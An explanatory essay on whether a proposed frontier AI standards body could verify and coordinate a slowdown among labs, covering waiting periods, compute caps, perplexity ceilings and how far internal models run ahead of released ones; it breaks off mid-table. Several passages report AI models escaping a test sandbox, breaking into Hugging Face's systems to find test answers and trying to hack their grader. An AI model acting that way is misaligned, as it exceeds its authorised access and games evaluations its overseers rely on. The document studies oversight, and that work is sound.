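# Can a standards body coordinate a slowdown among AI labs whose internal models it cannot inspect?

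## The proposed standards body and the doubt about it

A standards body writes common rules and tests for an industry. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States create one for frontier labs. These are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The body would test new models in the weeks before their release. If the dangers grew serious enough, it could also coordinate a slowdown, in which several labs agree to advance AI capabilities more slowly without stopping entirely. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since started to plan such a body themselves, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

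The standards body can test a finished model once it has access to it, but a slowdown would apply to work done inside the companies months earlier, much of it on models that nobody outside has ever used. It is not obvious how a body that first gets access to a model 30 days before release could tell whether anyone had slowed down. How serious this problem is depends partly on how labs make their models.

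### How a frontier model comes about

An AI model of the kind at issue is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for any input. Training sets these weights. In the first stage, pretraining, software processes an enormous quantity of text and other data, repeatedly adjusting the weights so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. A large run can occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Engineers save copies of the model along the way, so a working model exists well before the run ends.

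After pretraining, developers refine the model by training it on examples of good answers, and then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Much of the skill of recent models at programming and other long tasks comes from this stage. It has no natural end, because a lab can continue for as long as the scores improve. A lab can also make several products from one pretrained model.

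At some point in this process, the lab's own staff begin to use the model. An internal model is one, finished or still in training, that the lab has not released to customers or the public. Internal deployment is the lab's use of such a model for real work, above all for AI research. It matters here because it is the route to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces their successors. Anthropic argued in research published in June 2026 that its Claude models already wrote the large majority of the code going into the company's codebase, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

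Late in a model's development, the lab's safety staff test it for release. They measure what it can do and how it behaves, add safeguards, and sometimes bring in outside testers, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Department of Commerce. The lab then releases the model, either by offering it to customers online or by publishing its weights for anyone to download. In practice the stages overlap, and a lab may refine a model further after poor test results.

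So outsiders normally first see a model near the end of its development. For example, OpenAI initially agreed to restrict GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted, then released it to the public in July 2026 after negotiations and testing with the Commerce Department, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. Officials had real influence over who could use GPT-5.6 and when, but OpenAI had already built it by then.

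Labs never release some of their models. Later that July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an internal test environment, reached the open internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test OpenAI was running on them. One was a version of GPT-5.6. OpenAI described the other, more capable model as "an internal-only research prototype" that it had never meant to release. As Nolan recounts, Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing. A check that begins when a lab prepares a release would have missed the prototype.

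### What Hassabis proposed

The essay, which Hassabis published on 14 July 2026, is short and mostly about testing. He models the new body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a body that an industry funds and that sets and enforces rules for its members, often under a government agency. Hassabis expects most of the money to come from the AI industry, and the body would need a lot of it to hire first-rate technical staff and pay for the computing used in large-scale testing. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. In an interview with Axios, Hassabis went further and described a board with an independent majority.

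Membership would depend on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. The body would choose the benchmarks, set thresholds, and revise both as capabilities rose. A model that met the thresholds would be "Frontier-class", and the organisation that had it would be a Frontier Lab, regardless of its home country or whether it published the model's weights. Models below the thresholds would be exempt. Hassabis would encourage Frontier Labs to publish technical details of their models, keep their internal cybersecurity strong, vet key staff and fund safety research properly.

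Testing would be voluntary at first. Labs would share their models for review "up to 30 days before release". The essay sets no minimum, so a lab that shared its model a week before release would still comply. The assessors would test for dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards. They would initially develop the tests with the labs. Later they would write their own and keep them secret, because a lab that knows the tests can train its model to pass them, deliberately or not.

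Once the procedure had proved "effective and robust", in Hassabis's phrase, it could quickly be formalised. A frontier model would then have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the US market. This is the plan's only real sanction, and on any ordinary reading it does not cover internal deployment, so a lab that used a model only for its own research would have no reason to submit it.

Hassabis mentions a slowdown in a single clause, writing that the framework could be "ratcheted up" if the situation were serious enough, "including coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if deemed necessary". He does not say who would decide that a slowdown was necessary, what evidence they would use, which activities the labs would slow, or how anyone would check whether they had.

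In his essay, Hassabis also does not give the body a right to inspect training runs or internal models, or require labs to report them. An internal model might well exceed the benchmark thresholds, but only the lab could know. Third-party auditors would help with assessments and with designing new tests. The labs' other obligations concern what they publish, how they secure their systems, and how they handle weaknesses found after release.

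The essay is a sketch of a testing regime that Hassabis is trying to get started within months, so it need not explain how a clause about emergencies would work. But one of his reasons for acting is the need to keep control of "increasingly agentic, recursively self-improving systems", and recursive self-improvement takes place in internal deployment, before release and possibly without any release. The body he describes is therefore badly placed to observe the danger that would most plausibly lead someone to call for a slowdown.

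### From the essay to SAFA

Hassabis told Axios that the heads of the other major labs agreed with the idea at a high level, and that the body should ideally be operating before the end of 2026. By then Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had called for a stronger body, a federal agency with the power to block unsafe models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two companies on a body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* made the name SAFA public and reported that the three companies had changed the design and now planned to proceed without government oversight. They hoped to launch at the end of the year or early in 2027.

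Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted a federal overseer, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed the project in public, and the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government involved itself further (李, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*). In a separate arrangement on 29 September, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on voluntary safety standards that include independent audits (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*).

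As planned, SAFA would support outside testing of models before release and write rules for how companies report safety and security incidents. It would also turn labs' existing voluntary promises into definite practices and set the qualifications for independent auditors. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reports that these auditors would examine labs as well as models.

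As of late September 2026, the working group had not decided whether SAFA should run its own tests. CAISI already does some of this work, but 李 reports that part of the group doubted whether it had the resources to test current frontier models. The group had not settled SAFA's membership either. It expected to leave Meta and many developers of open models out of the first round of assessments, though SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models reached the threshold. The standards would be voluntary, according to 信報's *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構*, and Stan notes that nobody had set out what enforcement powers SAFA would have. If a self-regulatory organisation must both set rules and enforce them, the plan for SAFA on these accounts so far covered only setting them. The companies may have settled some of these questions since.

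SAFA looks less suited to coordinating a slowdown than Hassabis's earlier design. Shutting a model out of the US market takes the force of law, which three companies acting alone do not have. The September accounts of SAFA's functions also include nothing about coordinating a slowdown.

Two of the functions, however, do concern what happens inside the labs. A rule on incident reports would presumably have covered the Hugging Face breach, so outsiders would have learned that a powerful unreleased prototype existed. But they would have learned this only after something had gone wrong, and would have learned little about how fast OpenAI was moving. Auditors could in principle learn much more, but that depends on what they are allowed to examine, and the reported plan covers only their qualifications.

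SAFA also has opponents within the industry. The Straits Times reported that Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian company Cohere, has accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. 李 reports a similar worry among unnamed people in the industry, that SAFA could become a barrier to entry and make it hard for some competitors, especially developers of open models, to help set the standards. Whether or not these critics are right, companies that see SAFA as a club of their competitors will be slow to join it, and a slowdown that binds only the members gives everyone else a chance to catch up.

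### The demand for a way to slow down

"Pacing the Frontier", a public letter from employees of frontier AI companies, appeared on 28 July 2026, two weeks after the essay, and soon had more than 1,200 signatures. It is evidence that many people inside the labs want a means of slowing down. "Pacing" has since become the labs' own word for governing the speed of AI development without halting it. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list of signatories posted on GitHub, shows that 1,134 people had signed when the list was copied on 28 July, 267 of them anonymously. Of these, 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi), which reprints the text, notes that Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now owns xAI, is conspicuously absent among the leading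 developers.

The signatories write that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone can understand or control. They say that society may need more time, but that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing down together do not exist. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but they do not ask anyone to slow down now.

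Signing didn't commit people to much beyond that. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, would prefer the labs to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing is extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because having a plan is better than panicking. Both comments appear in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI came closest to addressing the problem of access. In a comment that thezvi reproduces, Wolfe asks for more transparency about frontier training, internal deployment and the pace of progress, and adds that an international race would also require coordination that the parties can verify.

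OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that pacing was "in everyone's interest", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September Amodei called outright for a slower pace, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis backed the call. A standards body with a mandate to coordinate a slowdown would be one way to meet this demand, and SAFA is the closest thing to one that anyone is building.

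### The argument against

The doubt about whether it could do the job comes to this:

1. A slowdown restricts work that labs do before release.
2. The standards body would not see that work.
3. Labs will not keep to limits that they cannot check on one another.
4. The body cannot obtain the access that it lacks.
5. Therefore, the body cannot coordinate a slowdown.

In the conclusion, "coordinate" should be read as getting the labs to actually slow down, which is what the letter's signatories want. Each lab will slow down only if it has good reason to believe that its rivals are slowing down too. In a weaker sense of "coordinate", the conclusion is plainly false. Even with no access to anything, the chair of the body could do something of some value by calling the heads of the labs together, proposing a limit and a starting date, and publishing the names of those who agreed.

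Even then, the argument needs a further premise, that nobody will check the labs if the standards body does not. A government agency might check them and pass on the results, and the body could then coordinate a slowdown without seeing any internal models itself. The premise is reasonable for SAFA at present, because its founders plan to operate without government oversight. It was less reasonable for Hassabis's original design, which gave federal agencies a role.

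Given that assumption, the argument depends on all four premises, and each could be false. A slowdown might restrict something outsiders can observe, such as releases or data centre construction. The hidden part of development might be small, or close in time to what the public sees. Labs might keep an agreement without checking on one another if each had enough to lose from its collapse. The standards body might also gain access to the labs' internal models.

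Hassabis's essay and the September accounts of SAFA include no right to inspect development. This is good evidence for premise 2, at least as a description of the body as now proposed, but it is hardly evidence for premise 4, which is about what the body could ever obtain. Labs have commercial reasons to keep their training methods from an organisation that their competitors help to run, and SAFA has no announced power to make them grant access. However, the companies that would have to grant it are the ones founding the body, and more than a thousand of their employees have signed a letter asking for the tools needed to slow down.

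## What a slowdown would restrict

Premise 1 is that a slowdown restricts work that labs do before release. Whether that is true depends on the kind of slowdown, which advocates often don't specify. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) describes pacing as choosing the speed of AI development, going faster while security and resilience are good and slower when more acceleration would overwhelm institutions. Leicht distinguishes this from a pause, which could end with developers resuming from a worse position. But he complains that "no one knows what [pacing] means" in practice, so opponents attack things that supporters don't want, and supporters promise benefits that would never arrive. He wants people to distinguish the types of pacing and consider the politics of each before anyone writes a bill.

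The term "slowdown" can refer to at least six different restrictions. For this argument, the most important feature of each is the fact that would determine whether a lab had complied.

| Form | What the lab agrees to do | Fact that settles compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed release | Keep a finished model from customers until a set date or condition | When customers could first use the model |
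| Cap on training computation | Spend no more than a set amount, or share, of its computing on making models more capable | How much computing the lab used, and for what |
| Postponed training run | Start a run later than it had planned | When the run started, and when it would otherwise have started |
| Waiting period | Keep a new model out of AI research for a fixed time after training | When training ended, and when the lab first used the model for research |
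| Ceiling on measured capability | Train no model that scores above a set level | The score of the lab's most capable model |
| Limit on the rate of progress | Let scores rise by no more than a set amount per year | The scores of successive models, and when each came into existence |

Anyone can find out when a lab released a model. The lab may be the only party that knows the rest.

### Why Amodei wants to go slower

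The reasons for slowing down help show which of these forms would help. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two. The first is that AI had been advancing far faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building the next generation, and that progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second is that OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face. Amodei describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the grader scoring them. The damage was small, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

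Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out attacks. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models go wrong in ways that researchers can learn from. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. He wants labs to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have, but he does not want training to halt.

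Both of his reasons concern events inside the labs. OpenAI was still testing the models that broke into Hugging Face, and a lab can use a model it never releases to speed up its research and develop better ones. Delaying release would therefore do little about either. It is better suited to preventing misuse by customers, and according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that detect harmful requests.

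### The waiting period

In November, Amodei (2026) proposed a restriction aimed directly at that use, though he still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* sets out five principles for a US law, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Some of the others also apply to development. As Parekh summarises them, labs would have to assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use it internally, and testers could block internal training as well as releases.

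Amodei treats recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, labs have for years used AI to write data-filtering code and make calculations on their chips more efficient. At the other end, a model would build its successor with no human involvement or understanding. Amodei calls this "full RSI" and thinks no company should attempt it. He uses the waiting period to draw a line between the two. After training a significantly more capable frontier model, a lab could not use it to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could later lengthen the wait substantially.

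The rule slows a loop in which a lab trains a model, uses it to speed up research, and so trains the next model sooner. Under the rule, the lab must keep using its older models for another two or three months before the new one can contribute. This lengthens the time between generations, but by less than the full wait, because the older models and the human researchers keep working.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself. During those two weeks, it will not use a frontier-advancing model for research meant to make later models more capable, but it may use the model for safety and security work. Parekh notes that Amodei presents Anthropic's voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

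The mathematician Olle Häggström finds the offer almost absurdly small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point at which Anthropic can no longer stop it. If no progress happens during the waits, six waits of 14 days add 84 days. He considers both assumptions optimistic. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where he thinks the only sensible thing is to stop the car. He had credited Amodei with wanting to slow to about 50, but revised that to 85 after the second essay.

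The wait that Amodei proposes for law would add up to more time. Six waits of 60 days come to 360 days, and six of 90 days to 540, or about a year and a half. That would fall within the "extra year or two" of Amodei's September essay, but only on the generous assumption that research stops during the waits. Waits of 14 days would fall far short even then. Häggström is right that Anthropic's rule gains little time. At most, it may show whether a lab can follow such a rule at all. He also objects that Anthropic will adopt the longer wait only if its competitors do. In his view, a company that may be on course to destroy the world should accept any delay unconditionally.

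The rule may be hard to follow because "after training" is not a clear date. Unless the rule also covered unfinished models, a lab could keep refining a model and use an unfinished copy for research before the restricted period began. Someone also has to decide which models advance the frontier and which tasks count as safety work. A new model that fixes a bug in software used for both safety experiments and ordinary training has arguably done both kinds of work.

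elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, describe a version that deals with the problem of unfinished copies. Under a lag of, say, three months, a lab could use only models at least that old for AI research, or else only models no more capable than the best it had trained three months earlier. On the second wording, it makes no difference whether training has finished. They also define a freeze, a fixed level of capability above which no model may do AI research at all.

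Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, has proposed a different trigger, under which a lab would have to release a model to the public before using it for internal research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, fears that this would create perverse incentives. The concern is understandable, since a lab in a hurry would have a new reason to release models early. An advantage of Patel's rule is that it starts from a public event. However, the only way to break the rule is to use a model internally before its release, and outsiders still could not tell whether a lab had done so.

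### Postponed runs and computing caps

Anthropic has also postponed the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 at the earliest, a delay of at least six weeks, to secure its model weights better and improve alignment. Parekh reports that no incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic may extend the delay. Amodei points out that six weeks is a long time when the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that OpenAI had also paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

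These steps are significant sacrifices if the companies describe them accurately, but a postponement is hard for a rival to verify. The rival has to know both when the run began and when the lab would otherwise have begun it. A lab whose new data centre was late, or whose data was not ready, could present an ordinary delay as restraint.

A training run that starts six weeks late does not necessarily produce its model six weeks late, because the lab's researchers can use the delay to improve their training methods. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that Anthropic has raised this problem about limits on pretraining in general.

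A cap on computation would restrict more of the process. In its simplest form, it limits the number of arithmetic operations in any one training run. But researchers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same number of operations, so a fixed cap allows better and better models. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reproduces a comment in which an employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggests that these efficiency gains account for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

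A cap can instead cover everything a lab does to make its models more capable, including the experiments that lead to more efficient methods. Larsen and Dean (2026) propose this kind of cap in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. In their example, a lab that spends 64% of its computing on capabilities research cuts that to about 20% and moves most of the difference to serving customers, which rises from 19% to 51% of the total. They roughly estimate that a cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They do not think a year is likely to be enough, and would use it to put a more durable policy in place.

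Such a cap limits only the share of a lab's computing that goes to research, however, so it would need to tighten as the lab added chips. Labs are buying chips quickly. If a lab cut research from 64% of its computing to 15%, it would be back to its original amount of research computing once its stock of chips was a little more than four times as large.

To check a lab's share of computing, an inspector would also have to know what all of the lab's chips were doing. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that the same is true of nearly every restriction on what goes into AI research, including a delay in internal deployment, because a lab can always try to do the prohibited work on chips that nobody is monitoring effectively. If Lifland is right, a waiting period takes roughly as much checking as a computing cap, even though it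 looks like a simple rule about two dates. On the merits, elifland and romeo narrowly prefer the cap, which slows a lab at once, but they would ideally add a waiting period for its longer-term effects.

### OpenAI's ceiling

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Brockman published on 30 November 2026, proposes restricting the models themselves by limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and labs would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Downes (2026), in a short commentary on the essay with the same title, calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

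That would be fair if the labs could move a limit whenever they reached it. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), an earlier essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, is more definite. It argues for a common measure and proposes that labs commit to not crossing a first limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

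The yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a pretrained model predicts text. A model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its score depends on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities, and perplexity is the number *e* raised to the power of the loss:

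loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives the first token of a two-token passage a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8, the negative logarithms are 0.69 and 2.08. The loss is their average, 1.39, and the perplexity is 4, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better on both scales, so a model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would be better, with a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

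The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI's loss on its own test text was about 0.99 at GPT-3.5, and that its models began to solve open mathematical problems once that loss had fallen to about 0.76. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but writes that he does not know what they will be. He also expects the main current methods of auditing a model's alignment to work less well by then. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the passage in full.

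Lorica observes that perplexity has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. A lab can also measure it at the end of pretraining, before months of refinement, and use it to forecast how strong the finished model will be, so a limit on perplexity could stop a dangerous model early. Choosing the limit is partly guesswork. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked when OpenAI published its figures that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

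Labs can't yet compare their scores. OpenAI measures its loss on internal code that it keeps out of training, and Anthropic uses its own code. They also divide text into tokens differently. If two equally good models each have a total loss of 1,000 on the same passage, but one lab's software divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other's into 1,300, their average losses per token are 1.00 and 0.77. The second lab then appears much closer to the ceiling. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this is not hard, and in principle they are right, because labs can divide by the number of characters instead. But the labs would still need to score the same text, and it would have to be text that none of them had trained on.

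### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He publishes Anthropic's loss curve, welcomes the idea of shared measures, and lists three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss.

Loss misses much of what makes a model capable because it does not reflect what reinforcement learning adds. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, yet it scores 137 to o3's 149. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), which reports these figures, concludes that OpenAI's proposed limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

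Don't Worry About the Vase notes that, by OpenAI's figures, pretraining barely advanced in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A pretraining ceiling set just below GPT-4's loss would have restricted almost none of OpenAI's progress in those years. Pretraining has improved a great deal since GPT-5.3, so a ceiling would restrict more now than it would have then. How much it would restrict in future depends on where labs find their next gains, and the ceiling would influence where they look.

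Kaplan also thinks that loss is easy to game, because a lab can make its score look worse without making the model any weaker. A model whose loss is 0.76 gives the right token a probability of about 47% on average. Suppose the lab spreads the model's probabilities more thinly, so that this figure falls to 40%, but keeps the model's first choice at every step the same. The loss then rises to 0.92, more than two-thirds of the way back to GPT-3.5. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) supports this concern with formal results showing that perplexity depends on a model's confidence as well as its accuracy, and does not always favour the more accurate of two models. An inspector could undo a trick this crude by rescaling the probabilities, but would need the model itself to do so, not just the lab's reported figure.

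Kaplan and Davidmanheim disagree somewhat about how much this counts against perplexity in particular. Kaplan argues that labs can game broad capability indices too, but at greater cost. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to game than most plausible measures, though very easy for a lab that deliberately sabotages its own score. Both could be right, since Kaplan is mostly thinking about labs that want to cheat and Davidmanheim about labs under ordinary pressure to look good.

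Kaplan's last objection is that limiting pretraining would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". Reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores well, so a badly designed task can teach a model to exploit the scoring. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Mowshowitz shares Kaplan's worry but thinks he takes Anthropic's alignment measurements too literally, although Kaplan himself calls them only suggestive evidence.

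Kaplan would still use loss, which he considers a far better measure of capability than total training computation. He would also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last of these is closest to what Amodei fears, but it depends on how a lab works, so nobody could measure it by testing a finished model.

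Zach Stein-Perlman, in a comment on Davidmanheim's post, objects that labs could obey a ceiling while continuing to improve their methods. Those improvements would accumulate, and capabilities could jump when the ceiling rose or when someone stole the methods. This objection would apply to a ceiling on any measure. Stein-Perlman would restrict the research itself, preferably with a computing cap and otherwise with a lag.

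### A limit on the rate of progress

A rate limit comes closest to the ordinary meaning of "slowdown". Amodei's September essay asks labs in democratic countries to agree on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress, but does not give a number. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses OpenAI published. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and under five months at the recent one. If labs agreed to a maximum of 0.05 a year, for example, it would take a little over a year.

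Kaplan's objections to loss apply here too, and dates pose a further problem. Cotra and Denain plot each model by its release date and leave an internal OpenAI model out of the fit. That is sensible for studying a trend, but using the same method to enforce a limit would encourage labs to hold models back. A lab that delayed each release by a few extra months would appear to be progressing more slowly, even if it trained its models just as fast. To limit the actual rate of progress, an inspector would need to know when each model existed, including those never released.

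### What a release test could check

Suppose the standards body had only the access described in Hassabis's essay, which is to a finished model for up to 30 days before release. It could easily check whether a lab had delayed a release, since release dates are public. It could also roughly check whether released models stayed under a capability ceiling, by running its own secret tests on every model a lab submitted. This check would be rough because scores depend on how well the testers draw out what a model can do, and because a lab can refine a model further after the test. If the ceiling were set in perplexity, the body would also need the pretrained model, since later training changes the model's predictions.

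The standards body could not check any of the other forms of slowdown. It could not tell from a finished model when pretraining started or what share of the lab's chips went to research. If an earlier model helped design the finished one, the body could not tell whether that help began three days or ninety days after the earlier model was trained. It could calculate how fast released models were improving, but a lab could meet a limit on that rate by delaying releases. The body could not check compliance with OpenAI's ceiling either, because the ceiling also covers models that labs train but never release.

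Premise 1 is therefore true of the slowdowns that Amodei and Pachocki propose, but not of all slowdowns. Someone might still defend a ceiling on releases as an indirect way to slow development. Labs train expensive models largely to sell them, so if they could not sell models above the ceiling, they would have less money and less reason to build them.

A ceiling on the models labs release might well work for a lab whose models were valuable only as products. But a model that speeds up AI research is valuable to its owner even without customers. A lab could use its strongest model to improve its methods, sell weaker models that stay below the ceiling, and be well ahead whenever the ceiling rose. The standards body would record perfect compliance while the gap between the models it tested and those the labs used internally kept growing.

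## How far internal models run ahead of what outsiders see

Premise 2, that the standards body would not see the work a slowdown restricts, is true of the body as planned. This lack of access would matter much less if labs released their models soon after making them, or if outsiders could work out most of what labs keep private.

The gap between internal and public models can mean the time since a lab trained its best model, the difference in capability between that model and the best public one, or the amount of the lab's own work that the model does. One of these can be large while another is small. For example, a lab might keep a finished model for half a year while its competitors release equally capable ones, or it might have a two-week-old model that already writes most of its code.

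### Intervals before release

Time is the easiest of these to measure, although labs rarely publish when they finished training a model. So each interval below starts from the earliest event with a known date, and the type of event varies by case.

| Model | Earliest dated event | Availability outside the lab | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI finishes training, August 2022 | General release, 14 March 2023 | About 7 months |
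| o3 | OpenAI announces test results, 20 December 2024 | General release, 16 April 2025 | 117 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's staff begin to use it, 24 February 2026 | Selected partners only, 7 April 2026 | 42 days |
| Astra | OpenAI is running training experiments, 20 July 2026 | Rollout begins, early September 2026 | At least 43 days |

OpenAI gave GPT-4's training date in the model's system card, a developer's report on what a model can do and how it behaved in safety tests. The o3 interval is harder to interpret. The ARC Prize Foundation, which ran one of the December tests, later reported that the o3 on sale in April was not the version it had tested.

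Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives an unusually full account of Mythos Preview. Early signs during training worried the company enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour alignment review before staff could use the model widely. It then offered the model only to organisations that maintain important software, largely because Mythos Preview was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The general public never got Mythos Preview, but by late June they had Claude Fable 5, one of two versions of a newer model that Anthropic (2026) describes. For most people, the wait was closer to four months than to 42 days.

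OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how the company's researchers use AI, dates experiments with Astra-class models to 20 July or earlier. On 1 September OpenAI said it would soon release Astra broadly, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), and The Rundown AI reports that the rollout had begun by 8 September. Astra must have existed for some time before these experiments, so the interval between its creation and its release is longer than these dates show.

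These are only four cases, all of which labs chose to document, but they suggest that a model meant for release now reaches some outsiders within a few months of reaching the lab's own staff. Hassabis's 30-day window would cover a good part of that gap. If Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to a standards body 30 days before 7 April, the assessors would have had it on 8 March, only 12 days after the staff did. With GPT-4, they would have waited about six months. Measured in time alone, premise 2 is weaker for recent models than it looks, provided that the lab uses the whole window and intends to release the model.

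However, earlier access would not help the assessors check compliance with a waiting period, because they could test Mythos Preview for weeks without learning whether Anthropic's researchers were using it to build its successor.

### What a lead is worth in capability

Converting a lead in time into a lead in capability requires a rate of progress. The best-known estimate comes from METR, which measures "time horizons". METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the human time at which the model's predicted chance of success is 50%. This measures how difficult a task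 the model can do, and the model may finish much faster than a person would.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A lead of *m* months then multiplies the time horizon by

2^(m / 3.6)

The longest horizon they found for a public model was 27 hours, which gives the figures in the last column.

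| Lead | Doublings | Task length, relative to public models | Horizon if the best public model manages 27 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.27 | 1.2 times | 33 hours |
| 42 days | 0.38 | 1.3 times | 35 hours |
| 4 months | 1.11 | 2.2 times | 58 hours |
| 6 months | 1.67 | 3.2 times | 86 hours |

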